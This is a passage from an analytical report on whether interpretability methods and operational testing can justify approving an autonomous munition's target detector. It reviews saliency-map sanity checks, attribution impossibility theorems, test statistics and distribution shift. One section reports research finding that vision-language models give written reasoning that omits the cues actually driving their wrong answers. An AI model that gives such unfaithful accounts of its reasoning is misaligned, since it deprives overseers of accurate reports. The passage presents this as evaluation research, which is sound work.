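Rudin suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the deployer has to prove that no interpretable model performs as well. The evidence on accuracy is mixed, so a reviewer cannot assume the result of this comparison, which is a reason to make manufacturers run it.

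### Looking for features inside the network

Engineers can also examine the internal values of an ordinary detector, but a single value often responds to several unrelated things. A network may represent more features than it has units by spreading each feature over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate the features again. It takes a list of internal values h and computes a longer list f, from which it reconstructs the original:

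f = max(0, W(h − b)), ĥ = Vf + c

Training adjusts the weights W and V and the constants b and c so that ĥ comes close to h, while a penalty keeps most entries of f at zero. The result might be 8,000 features computed from 500 internal values, with only 30 active for a particular image. Engineers then try to name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most strongly. *Position* (2025) reserves the term "interpretable feature" for features whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept.

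Sparse autoencoders became popular for studying language models, but *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) also found meaningful features in several types of vision model. They appeal to a reviewer mainly because nobody has to think of the concept beforehand. An occlusion test reveals the influence of mud only if someone covers the mud, and a concept test only if someone collects pictures of it, whereas an autoencoder might turn up a feature for old tyres that no one had suspected.

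The names that engineers give to features can be wrong. The pictures that activate a feature most strongly are most helpful when the feature responds to one spot in the image, and *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) reports features that don't. A set of similar pictures also doesn't show that the feature affects the output, as *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes in a study of a network that classifies aircraft. To test that, engineers have to change the feature and run the rest of the network again. If the scores for silage heaps fall when they set the supposed tyre feature to zero, the feature contributes to those false alarms, even if "tyre" is the wrong name for it.

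## How far those explanations can be trusted

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computed. A reviewer cannot judge this by looking at a saliency map, because nobody has a correct map of the example detector to compare it with. A map centred on the turret may look convincing only because a person would have looked there too. Researchers therefore test the methods in cases where they know part of the answer, for instance after erasing what a network has learned or planting a misleading cue in its training pictures. An assessor, an engineer who checks the manufacturer's explanations for the reviewer, can run most of the same tests on the munition's detector.

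### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests. In the first, the assessor calculates a map for the trained network, replaces the weights with random numbers and calculates the map again. If the map stays the same, it cannot have shown what the trained network learned, because the randomised network has learned nothing about vehicles. The researchers randomised the layers one after another, starting from the output. In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a network trained on them could only memorise the labels, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

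Maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same map however many layers the researchers randomised. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines in any picture and needs no training. Integrated gradients gave mixed results. The signs of the values changed almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the bird in the photograph was still recognisable in maps that showed only the size of the values. An officer could easily mistake such a map for an explanation, even though the network had learned nothing.

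*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the pictures used. When pictures contained two objects but only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. The assessor should therefore run the test on military scenes with several vehicles in view rather than rely on published results for photographs of birds. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both of the 2018 tests to pretrained detectors, which are closer to the munition's software than the original classifiers were.

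Some newer networks do well on the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image classifier whose built-in maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised its weights. But passing shows only that a map depends on the weights somehow, while the reviewer wants to know whether the map is right about the mud.

### The husky and the flute

The assessor should also ask for saliency maps for the labels that the detector rejected. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a husky produces essentially the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". She objects to the common practice of publishing only the map for the correct label. Saliency maps tend to highlight edges, so they can look sensible even when the network is always wrong, and a reader who sees only one map may wrongly conclude that both the method and the network are good.

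For the vehicle at the edge of the field, the assessor would compare the map for "armoured vehicle" with those for "lorry" and "tractor". If all three highlight the same outline, they show which part of the image mattered but give no reason to prefer one label over another. The maps could still be accurate, because a turret may raise the score for one label and lower it for another, and a map that shows only the size of the effect would highlight it both times. Using different colours for positive and negative effects would remove this ambiguity.

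### Cues that stand out in the picture

Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) used a saliency map to show that a network recognised horses partly by a photographer's watermark, which is probably the best-known success of such maps. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the map had detected the network's reliance on the watermark or had only highlighted something conspicuous.

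Researchers trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, so it helped to identify dogs. In the second it appeared on half of each, and in the third on none. The networks trained on the first version used the watermark, because their score on a standard measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer associated with dogs.

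The researchers calculated maps for all the networks with five attribution methods, including integrated gradients. In watermarked pictures, the marked area typically received about twice the average importance, whichever version the network had trained on. The presence of a watermark explained between 45 and 67 per cent of the variation in the area's importance, while whether the watermark had been a useful or an uninformative cue in training explained at most 3 per cent. The watermark received the most importance in networks trained without watermarks. When the researchers recoded the pictures so that dark pixels had high numbers, the networks performed about as well as before, but two of the methods assigned the watermark less importance instead of more.

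This makes it harder to discover from a map that the detector relies on mud. Wet, churned ground is full of sharp, bright edges, so a map might highlight it even if the detector ignored it. The study has limits, most of which it acknowledges. It used one common type of network and default settings. It discarded the signs of the importance values, although the signs were the part of integrated gradients that responded to the weights in the 2018 tests. It did not test Grad-CAM or methods that cover parts of the image.

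### Whether people find a planted cue

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied an assessor's usual situation, where nobody knows which spurious cue to look for. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of a single class. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to other pictures changed the output to that class more than 85 per cent of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10 per cent of the time.

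The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For the dog pictures, maps of networks that relied on the tag scored between 0.71 and 0.88, depending on the method, and maps of networks that did not rely on it scored between 0.73 and 0.81. With plain gradients, which had passed the 2018 randomisation tests, the map of the network that did not rely on the tag was closer to the ideal. For the hand X-rays, maps of networks that relied on the tag were closer to the ideal, and the gap was wider than for the dog pictures. No attribution method reliably revealed the blurred background.

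The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For networks that relied on a planted cue, the median was 4 among people who saw only the network's outputs. Among those who also saw an explanation but had no warning about possible cues, it was 3 for every type of explanation. The explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but not enough to reject the network. After a warning, only people who saw concept-based explanations rejected it, with a median of 2. The median was still 3 among those who saw saliency maps.

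Other researchers are more optimistic. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also considers cues that the user doesn't know about, and proposes a measure for comparing different types of explanation. Its subtitle, a direct reply to the earlier paper, includes the claim that some post hoc explanations "may be effective". The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes an experiment with a network that distinguished huskies from wolves. For every attribution method tested, people who saw the network's saliency maps learned more about its behaviour than people who saw a control map unrelated to the network.

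These results are compatible, because a map can teach people something about a network and still fail to alert them to a cue they haven't thought of. For a visible cue that someone already suspects, Adebayo and colleagues recommend choosing pictures that contain the cue and calculating the map for the label associated with it. For the example munition, that means pictures of vehicles on mud and the label "armoured vehicle". The assessor should also compare the map with one from a detector known not to rely on mud, because a highlighted patch of mud is little evidence that the munition's network relies on it if both maps highlight the patch.

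### What the impossibility theorems prove

Integrated gradients and Shapley values have two properties usually seen as strengths. They are complete, meaning that the contributions add up to the change in score from the baseline. They are also linear, meaning that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, every feature gets the contribution it would get on its own. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the contributions from any method with both properties can be useless for predicting how the score would respond to a change in a feature.

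An invented score with a single feature shows how this can happen. The feature is the darkness of the ground, which is 0 in the baseline and 1 in the picture, and the score is 0.38 at the baseline and 0.88 in the picture. Completeness then fixes the contribution at 0.50. In one detector, the score might reach 0.88 when the darkness is 0.5 and then stay level. In another, it might stay at 0.38 until the darkness reaches 0.9 and then climb steeply to 0.88. If the ground dries a little and its darkness falls to 0.95, the first detector still gives 0.88, but the second gives 0.63 and the munition does not dive. The contribution is 0.50 for both detectors, so the reviewer cannot tell from it which one the munition carries.

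The general theorem covers any number of features and any two kinds of local behaviour that a user wants to distinguish. Suppose the assessor wants to know from the contributions alone whether a detector responds to small changes in the ground. Sensitivity is the probability of correctly flagging a detector that does, and specificity the probability of correctly clearing one that doesn't, each for the least favourable detector of its kind. Then

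specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

An assessor who ignored the map and tossed a coin would get 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit.

The theorem rests on two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its value in the picture and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes that interests the user, as a black frame normally does. The second is that the possible networks are varied enough to combine any given behaviour near the picture with simple piecewise linear behaviour further away. Neural networks of ordinary size meet this condition, but linear models do not, and for those the contributions are a reliable guide.

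Because this is a worst-case result, it doesn't prove that any particular detector's map is wrong. The maps might be more reliable for trained networks than for the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this with networks trained on eight real datasets, three of them made up of images. On the images, every method they tried, including plain gradients, performed close to random guessing. But they tested individual pixels, and a reviewer wants to know about a whole patch of mud, so the experiment is weaker evidence against maps of larger regions.

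The theorem also leaves several options open. Gradients are reliable for small enough changes if the score varies smoothly at that point. The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM and D-RISE because they lack the two properties, but nobody has proved when masking methods are reliable. The assessor can also change the picture and rerun the network, many times if necessary. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect, with no false alarms, over 90 per cent of the cases in which changing ten pixels by 5 per cent moves the output by more than 1 per cent. At 133 frames a second, those runs would take two and a half minutes.

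The calculation assumes a limit on how steeply the score can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. An assessor could not test every possible change to a frame this way, but could easily test the effect of replacing mud with tarmac in a few hundred pictures.

### Stability and manipulation

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved a further theorem about features that tend to occur together in the training data, as mud and tracks might. No ranking of such features can be faithful to each network, stable when someone retrains the network, and complete, meaning that it ranks every feature. They checked the proof by computer. Two training runs with different random starting values can produce equally accurate detectors, one relying more on mud and the other more on tracks, so a ranking that stays the same must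 be wrong about one of them. The only way to avoid this is to rank the features as tied.

In the researchers' survey of 77 public datasets, 68 per cent had unstable rankings. Most of their evidence comes from tabular data, not images. They recommend averaging the importance values over at least 25 separately trained models, which would be sensible for someone studying the data. It would not help a weapons reviewer, who needs to know about the one detector the munition carries. The theorem also means that the manufacturer has to produce new explanations after retraining, since the old ones may be wrong even if the accuracy is the same.

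Explanations should also stay much the same when the image changes slightly. The assessor can take two successive video frames in which the score barely changes, say from 0.88 to 0.87, and compare the maps. If the highlight moves from the turret to the ground, either the method is unstable or the detector responded to something different in the second frame. Covering the turret in both frames would help show which. The assessor should repeat the comparison with different settings and a different method, because research cited by Clark and colleagues shows that attribution methods are unstable across settings and inconsistent with one another.

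Someone may also manipulate an explanation on purpose. Adebayo and colleagues noted in 2018 that two research groups had already altered saliency maps through deliberate attacks. A manufacturer that wants a contract has a motive to supply attractive maps, even if it only chooses the best ones. The reviewer should therefore insist that the assessor receive the same weights that will go into the munition, use pictures the manufacturer hasn't seen, and calculate the maps independently. If a map and a covering experiment identify different parts of a picture as important, the assessor should investigate before accepting either.

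### Background clutter in radar images

Radar researchers have documented one spurious cue in military data unusually well. Networks trained on the MSTAR radar images recognise ten types of military vehicle with about 99 per cent accuracy, but they rely partly on the ground around the vehicles, which differs between types in the same way in the training and test images. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) traced part of the problem to the ratio between a vehicle's brightness and that of its background, which was characteristic of each type. When the researchers randomised this ratio, the networks relied less on the background, though the larger ones still used its texture.

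*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* measured how much information the background contains. The study trained and tested networks on whole images, on images blacked out except for the vehicle and its immediate surroundings, and on images with only the vehicle blacked out. It repeated the experiment on ATRNet-STAR, a newer and larger set of radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. The last row of the table gives results for networks trained on two simple scenes and tested on factory, urban and woodland scenes.

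| Images | Whole image | Vehicle only | Background only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 98.5% | 73.3% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8% | 87.3% | 63.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 30.8% | 6.9% | 2.5% |

In MSTAR, a frame of ground only 16 pixels wide was enough to identify the vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time. Because the study trained a separate network for each column, this result shows that the ground can identify the vehicle, but not how much an ordinary network relies on it. The results for new scenes are better evidence of that reliance. Networks that had never seen the background did eight percentage points better on those scenes, so the background had evidently misled the others. A network that had already trained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more.

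Li and colleagues directly measured how much eight ordinary networks relied on the background, by calculating Shapley values for the vehicle, its shadow and the background. The background accounted for 27 to 50 per cent of the score, and in four of the networks its share was larger than the vehicle's. The network with the largest background share also had the highest test accuracy, 98.2 per cent, so a reviewer choosing by accuracy alone would have picked it.

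According to *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods owed their high scores to clutter shared by the training and test images. Heiligers and Huizing applied Grad-CAM, which produces saliency maps, to a network in 2018 and found that the network relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicle types. The maps were correct, but specialists had already known about this cue for more than a decade. The conditions were also favourable, because the vehicle sits in the middle of each image and even a coarse map can separate it from the ground.

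### Reasons given in words

Instead of heat maps, a manufacturer might offer written reasons, such as "tracked vehicle with a long gun, parked under trees". Vision-language models, which accept images and produce text, can easily write such reasons, but they don't necessarily reflect how the model reached its answer.

Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, asked models about the colours of simple shapes and added marks to the image that pointed to a wrong answer. They selected 50 scenes in which one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had answered correctly without the marks. With the marks, it chose the wrong answer in 44 scenes, and in 40 of those its written reasoning did not mention the marks. In one scene it called a purple shape red, as if it had seen that colour.

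The researchers then added a misleading text hint. Most of the model's answers now mentioned at least one of the cues, but more of them were wrong, 49 out of 50. Of these 49, 35 mentioned the text but not the marks. When the researchers asked for visual evidence and an acknowledgement of any cues on 40 scenes with both cues, every wrong answer mentioned at least one cue, but the number of wrong answers stayed at 39. An operator who sees a misleading cue mentioned in an explanation therefore has no reason to think the model has resisted it.

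*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used a test that an assessor could adapt for a targeting aid. It removed one object from each of several thousand photographs with an image editor and measured how much this changed the probabilities eight open models gave their answers. It then checked whether the models' reasons mentioned the object. The reasons sometimes omitted objects whose removal had a large effect and mentioned others whose removal had little. Explanations written after the answer matched these effects more closely than reasoning written before it. A targeting aid might fail the same test by citing a vehicle's gun barrel when erasing the barrel doesn't change its answer.

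Both papers relied mainly on open models much smaller than the strongest ones now available, so the error rates may not apply to those. The example munition poses a more basic problem because its detector produces boxes and scores but no text. A separate language model could be given the frame and generate an explanation of why the object was an armoured vehicle, but even if that explanation described the picture very well, it would not be evidence of what the detector had computed.

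### Finding faults during development

People who defend these methods can accept most of this criticism and still argue that imperfect maps are useful to developers. An engineer who sees mud highlighted in several false alarms can replace it with tarmac and check whether the scores fall, rather than trusting the map. The test takes an afternoon, and if the scores do fall, the map has led to a real fault that nobody might otherwise have looked for. The Swedish defence research report listed by We Count takes a similar view, but calls for more research on whether the techniques can also help operators or ensure that military systems comply with the law.

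This reply is persuasive as long as somebody does the follow-up test. Clark and colleagues would object that a highlighted cue may be harmless. A network can use a watermark's pixels to subtract the watermark's effect from the animal underneath, and an engineer who corrected this would make the network worse. In their experiment, networks trained with watermarks on half of the cats and half of the dogs performed about equally well with and without watermarks. A detector might likewise use the mud around a vehicle to discount the mud splashed on its hull. If removing the surrounding mud changed the score, the engineer would know that the mud matters, but would still need pictures of tanks and tractors with and without mud around them to find out whether it causes mistakes.

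Maps are much less useful for ruling out a suspected flaw in a detector. If none of them highlights the mud, the detector may be ignoring it, or the method may have missed it. Every attribution method in the 2022 experiment tended to miss the blurred background. A developer can accept that risk because other tests will follow, but a reviewer who is about to sign the approval should order the trials on wet ground, even if every map in the file is centred on a turret.

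## What test results can show without an explanation

If a reviewer would order trials on wet ground whatever the saliency maps showed, they might ask why the file needs the maps. Good results in enough trials may be sufficient reason to approve the example munition, even though nobody knows what its detector relies on.

### The argument from medicine

London (2019), writing about medical AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Black‐Box Medical Decisions*, argues that careful testing matters more than explanation where knowledge of causes is patchy, and that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice". Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works, and they have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century although the reason it works remains uncertain. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred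 radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

London recommends that regulators limit each system, even one with a good score, to the specific tasks for which it has been validated. Developers should test it on several datasets that reflect the variety of real settings, look for the conditions in which it fails, compare it with ordinary care in trials that follow patients, and keep auditing it afterwards. For the munition, this would mean operating limits, field trials and monitoring in service.

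Durán and Formanek (2018) gave a more general theory in *Grounds for trust*. They called it computational reliabilism and first applied it to computer simulations. On this theory, people are justified in believing a program's output without tracing its computation if the program is reliable, meaning that its outputs are true most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from validation, from checks that the results hold up when settings vary, from the record of earlier programs and from expert knowledge.

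In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Jongsma applied the theory to medicine and added an objection to explanations. The doctor cannot follow the workings of the program that produces a heat map either, and so needs a reason to trust it too. They also argued that a reliable diagnosis is not enough to justify a treatment. Likewise, a commander who rightly believes that the target is a tank still has to consider who is in the house behind it.

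Durán (2025) argues in *Beyond transparency* that accuracy alone doesn't make a program reliable. His example is a network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from other people by their faces. It scored 0.954 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy. Durán argues that this score gives no reason to believe that a given person is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions, not on the distance between someone's eyes. A detector designed to recognise enemy fighters by their clothing would have the same problem, however well it matched the labels in its test set. There is more reason to trust the munition's detector, because a vehicle's visible shape has a good deal to do with whether it is armoured.

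The comparison with medicine has limits. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that aspirin works the same way year after year, whereas many algorithms change, and an algorithm may be reliable in one place and time but not in another. They imagine a program that correctly associates a district near a toxic factory with severe cancer. If the factory closes five years later, the program may then overestimate the danger, and doctors may operate on tumours that would never have harmed anyone. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised controlled trials could reveal this overtreatment, and an army cannot run such a trial on a real enemy before a war.

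Medicine is also more cautious about systems that act alone. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides and accepts the case against autonomous black-box algorithms, but not the case against every medical AI system that lacks explainability. The munition is more like those autonomous algorithms than like a program that advises a doctor, because it can dive without anyone's approval.

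### How many trials are enough

Let a trial be one pass of the munition over one civilian vehicle, and a failure be a false alarm with a score above the threshold of 0.80. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below p need this chance to be no higher than 5 per cent, which gives

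n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p)

A shortcut is to divide 3 by p. The last column of the table shows what each failure rate would mean for a flight past 20 civilian vehicles.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, no failures | Trials needed, one failure | Chance of a false alarm per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 18% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 | 0.2% |

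A single failure increases the number of trials needed by more than half. The testers also have to choose the number of trials in advance, because testing until the results look good would overstate their confidence. If the engineers retrain the detector to fix the failure, the testers should restart the count.

Even 0.1 per cent may be too high. An army that sent out 500 munitions, each of which passed 20 civilian vehicles, could expect about ten of them to attack one. Developers of self-driving cars face a more extreme version of this problem. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) estimates that such cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety, which would take existing fleets tens and sometimes hundreds of years. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that operational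 testing becomes more important because machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining assurance, but that for some systems the required reliability is too high for testing alone to demonstrate.

An army could probably test the munition in 3,000 passes over tractors and lorries. Staging 30,000 passes in varied terrain and weather would take much more work, and few ministries are likely to pay for it.

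### Ten tanks among a thousand civilian vehicles

A low false-alarm rate doesn't guarantee that most alarms are correct. Suppose the detector finds 95 per cent of tanks and wrongly marks 1 per cent of civilian vehicles. On a test set of 1,000 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, it marks 950 tanks and 10 civilian vehicles, so about 99 per cent of its alarms are right. In a search area with 10 tanks among 1,000 civilian vehicles, it would mark on average 9.5 tanks and 10 civilian vehicles, so only about 49 per cent of its alarms would be right. A munition that dives at the first object it marks there would hit a civilian vehicle about half the time.

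The proportion of correct alarms falls as the attack succeeds. Once other munitions have destroyed eight of the ten tanks, only about 16 per cent of the alarms are correct, although the detector is the same. For 99 per cent of alarms to be correct with all ten tanks present, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 10,000. Demonstrating that rate would take about 31,000 trials without a false alarm.

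The reviewer should therefore ask for the two error rates separately, and the commander has to estimate how many civilian vehicles are in the area. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that records that don't distinguish false alarms from misses can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. A manufacturer might truthfully report four mistakes on 5,000 objects, an error rate of 0.08 per cent. But if the objects were 4,800 armoured vehicles and 200 civilian ones, and all four mistakes were false alarms, the false-alarm rate was 2 per cent.

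### Why trials are rarely independent

These calculations assume that the result of one trial doesn't make the same result more likely in the next. Video makes it easy to violate this assumption. At 30 frames a second, 100 seconds over one tractor yields 3,000 frames of the same tractor in the same light. In their self-driving example, Salako and Muhammad count each decision, not each sensor reading, as an observation, and they warn that successive decisions may also be linked. For the munition, the whole pass should count as one trial, since a false alarm in any frame could start a dive.

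Separate passes can also repeat each other. If the testers make 3,000 passes over the same 60 vehicles, and the detector gets each vehicle either right every time or wrong every time, they have in effect run 60 trials. If the detector gets all 60 right, the testers can rule out only failure rates above about 4.9 per cent.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, review why software failures cluster. A system's surroundings may keep giving it inputs that it handles badly, or conditions may get steadily harder, as when an aircraft flies into a storm. An initial error may also corrupt the program's internal state. The example detector processes each frame separately, so an error in one frame can't corrupt the next, but its failures may still cluster because a munition that enters a wet valley may encounter one muddy harvester after another.

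Salako and Zhao found that when failures can cluster, a test record with no failures can in some scenarios justify less confidence than a record with some failures. A likely reason is that a long run of successes fits a reliable system, but also fits a system whose failures come in long runs that the testers haven't yet encountered. An isolated failure with successes on either side is some evidence against long runs of failures.

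### When conditions change

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a trial of an experimental target-recognition program. As Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. With this data the program was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence was 90 per cent. Simpson blamed the training data.

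The account comes from an official's remarks and doesn't include the number of images tested. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it is unclear which change caused the failure. The account is still a clear warning about thresholds, because a threshold of 0.80 would stop few of the wrong detections if the munition's scores stayed that high after a similar change.

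*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group ARI, argues that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment will produce confident but wrong outputs in another. In radar experiments, networks did far worse in unfamiliar scenes. These results make the drop in accuracy credible, but they don't show that it will be as large for every detector.

Testers found the Air Force program's weakness without needing an explanation, by changing the view and counting the errors, much as London would recommend. The difficulty is testing such changes before the enemy or the weather causes them.

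Less dramatic changes also affect the estimate, because a failure rate from trials is an average over the conditions in those trials. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 0.1 per cent on dry ground and 5 per cent on wet mud. If a tenth of the trials take place on mud, the average is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

In an autumn campaign with 80 per cent of the vehicles on mud, the false alarm rate would be about 4 per cent. A commander could work this out from the separate figures before launching, but with only the average would expect about a seventh of the actual number of false alarms.

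An enemy will influence the mixture of conditions. If the detector finds 95 per cent of ordinary tanks but only 40 per cent of tanks covered in tyres, the enemy has an obvious reason to cover them all. With ten disguised tanks among 1,000 civilian vehicles, the detector would raise on average four correct alarms and ten false ones, so only about 29 per cent of its alarms would be right. The disguise therefore also makes each strike more likely to hit a civilian, because a munition that fails to detect the tanks keeps searching.

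A Ukrainian weapon maker told Air Force Times that autonomous targeting is effective in massive offensive operations "where targets are not camouflaged". Testers can ask officers to try to fool the detector with camouflage, which may reveal serious weaknesses. But they can't use the results to predict how often the detector will fail in the next war, because they don't know which tricks the enemy will use or how often.

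### Test guidance, simulation and subgroups

The US Department of Defense has issued several documents on testing such systems since late 2024. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (Department of Defense, 2024) sets out procedures for live-fire testing and for operational testing, in which troops use a system under realistic conditions. *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (Department of Defense, 2025) covers the earlier tests that engineers use to find faults while they can still change the design. The department added a guidebook on autonomous systems in September (Department of Defense, 2025). CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre, explains that guidebooks advise testers on how to meet the requirements set in manuals.

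Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, urge the department to treat testing as a process that starts at the beginning of a system's life rather than as a single event. The department's test office acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that many AI components have become hard to test comprehensively and that the methods and tools are still emerging. This weakens the case for relying on performance alone, because London's argument assumes that somebody knows how to test the system well.

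States in Geneva disagreed about how closely tests must resemble war. According to the United Nations transcript, Mexico, Australia and Ukraine wanted the September 2026 text to mention realistic simulations. The UK thought simulations might be unnecessary where other means could establish the expected performance. Utrecht University's delegation worried that deleting "variable" before "environments" would allow tests in a few settings unlike those of actual use. It proposed "representative and anticipated" environments instead. This wording seems better than "variable", because testers could vary the weather and still leave out farms where the weapon would be used.

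Simulation is attractive because pictures of enemy weapons are scarce. A program can generate a tank in fog at dawn from forty angles, or 30,000 tractors, at little cost. But making no errors on 30,000 generated tractors is evidence about real ones only if the detector responds to both in the same way. Generated mud may lack whatever in real mud raises the score. Testers can check this by recreating several hundred real passes in the simulator and comparing the scores, although they would learn little about conditions for which they have no real passes. The simulator also contains only what its programmers thought to include.

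Breaking results down by subgroup makes them more useful but multiplies the number of trials needed. Six types of civilian vehicle in three kinds of terrain and four kinds of weather make 72 combinations. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 per cent in each takes 72 × 299 = 21,528 trials without a failure, and ruling out 0.1 per cent takes more than 215,000. With 299 trials each, if the true rate were 1 per cent in all 72 combinations, three or four would probably still pass by luck. Testers with a limited budget therefore have to decide which combinations to test most, and a suspicion about what the detector relies on would help them choose.

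### Monitoring after fielding

The munition's record in service can correct an estimate from trials. Suppose the trials implied that no more than 1 per cent of strikes in a certain area would hit civilian vehicles, but 3 of the first 40 strikes there hit one. If the estimate were right and the strikes were independent, the chance of three or more such hits would be below 1 per cent, so the army should suspend the munition there even if nobody has found the cause. Before the first launch, the army could decide how many such hits would lead it to suspend the munition.

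Monitoring of this kind depends on someone finding out what each munition hit. Salako and Muhammad describe how hard it is to judge the decisions of a safety monitor in a self-driving car. If the monitor lets the car continue, later recordings may show whether that was right. If it brakes, a safe outcome doesn't prove that braking was necessary, and analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. With the munition, by contrast, investigators may be able to identify a wreck, but nobody is likely to check the tanks and tractors it passed over without diving, so the tanks it should have attacked go uncounted. Salako and Muhammad also caution that their method doesn't account for doubt about the correct answer, which will be common when the evidence is a burnt-out vehicle behind enemy lines.

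Governments may not pay for the investigators either. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reports that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90 per cent. He also cut Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one. An army that doesn't look for civilian casualties will record few of them, even if it causes many.

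War on the Rocks argues that generative models have made "test now, deploy forever" obsolete because they change constantly. The example detector changes only when it is updated, but the seasons and the enemy change in the meantime, so it also needs continued testing.

### Conditions nobody thought to test

Testing a weapon on a random sample of scenes can reveal problems nobody has imagined, which a checklist can't do. If testers take 3,000 scenes at random from drone footage of the expected battlefield, silage heaps will appear in the sample about as often as they appear on the ground, whether or not anyone has thought of them. A condition present in one scene in 1,000 has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once. A condition present in one scene in 10,000 has only a 26 per cent chance, and a single appearance may not cause an error that the testers notice. Testers also can't sample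 scenes from a war that hasn't started, or scenes showing a disguise that the enemy hasn't invented yet.

Test data can also share a fault with the training data. London discusses a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives but ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. The researchers, Rich Caruana and colleagues, preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and adjust the weight given to asthma.

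London replies that the network was right about patients who receive standard care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care. This defence is fair, but it also shows a weakness of testing. Further records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the low risk, because the asthma patients in them had also received the extra care. Someone had to notice how the network treated asthma and know why that could be dangerous. Similarly, a detector trained on footage of an evacuated front might treat almost any large vehicle in a field as armoured. Fresh footage from the same front would confirm its accuracy while the area remained evacuated, but the detector could mistake farm vehicles for armoured ones once farmers returned.

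An explanation can help by suggesting a test. Durán and Jongsma are right that a heat map needs its own justification, but a map that highlights tyres is reason enough to photograph silage heaps, which are often weighed down with tyres, and count the false alarms.

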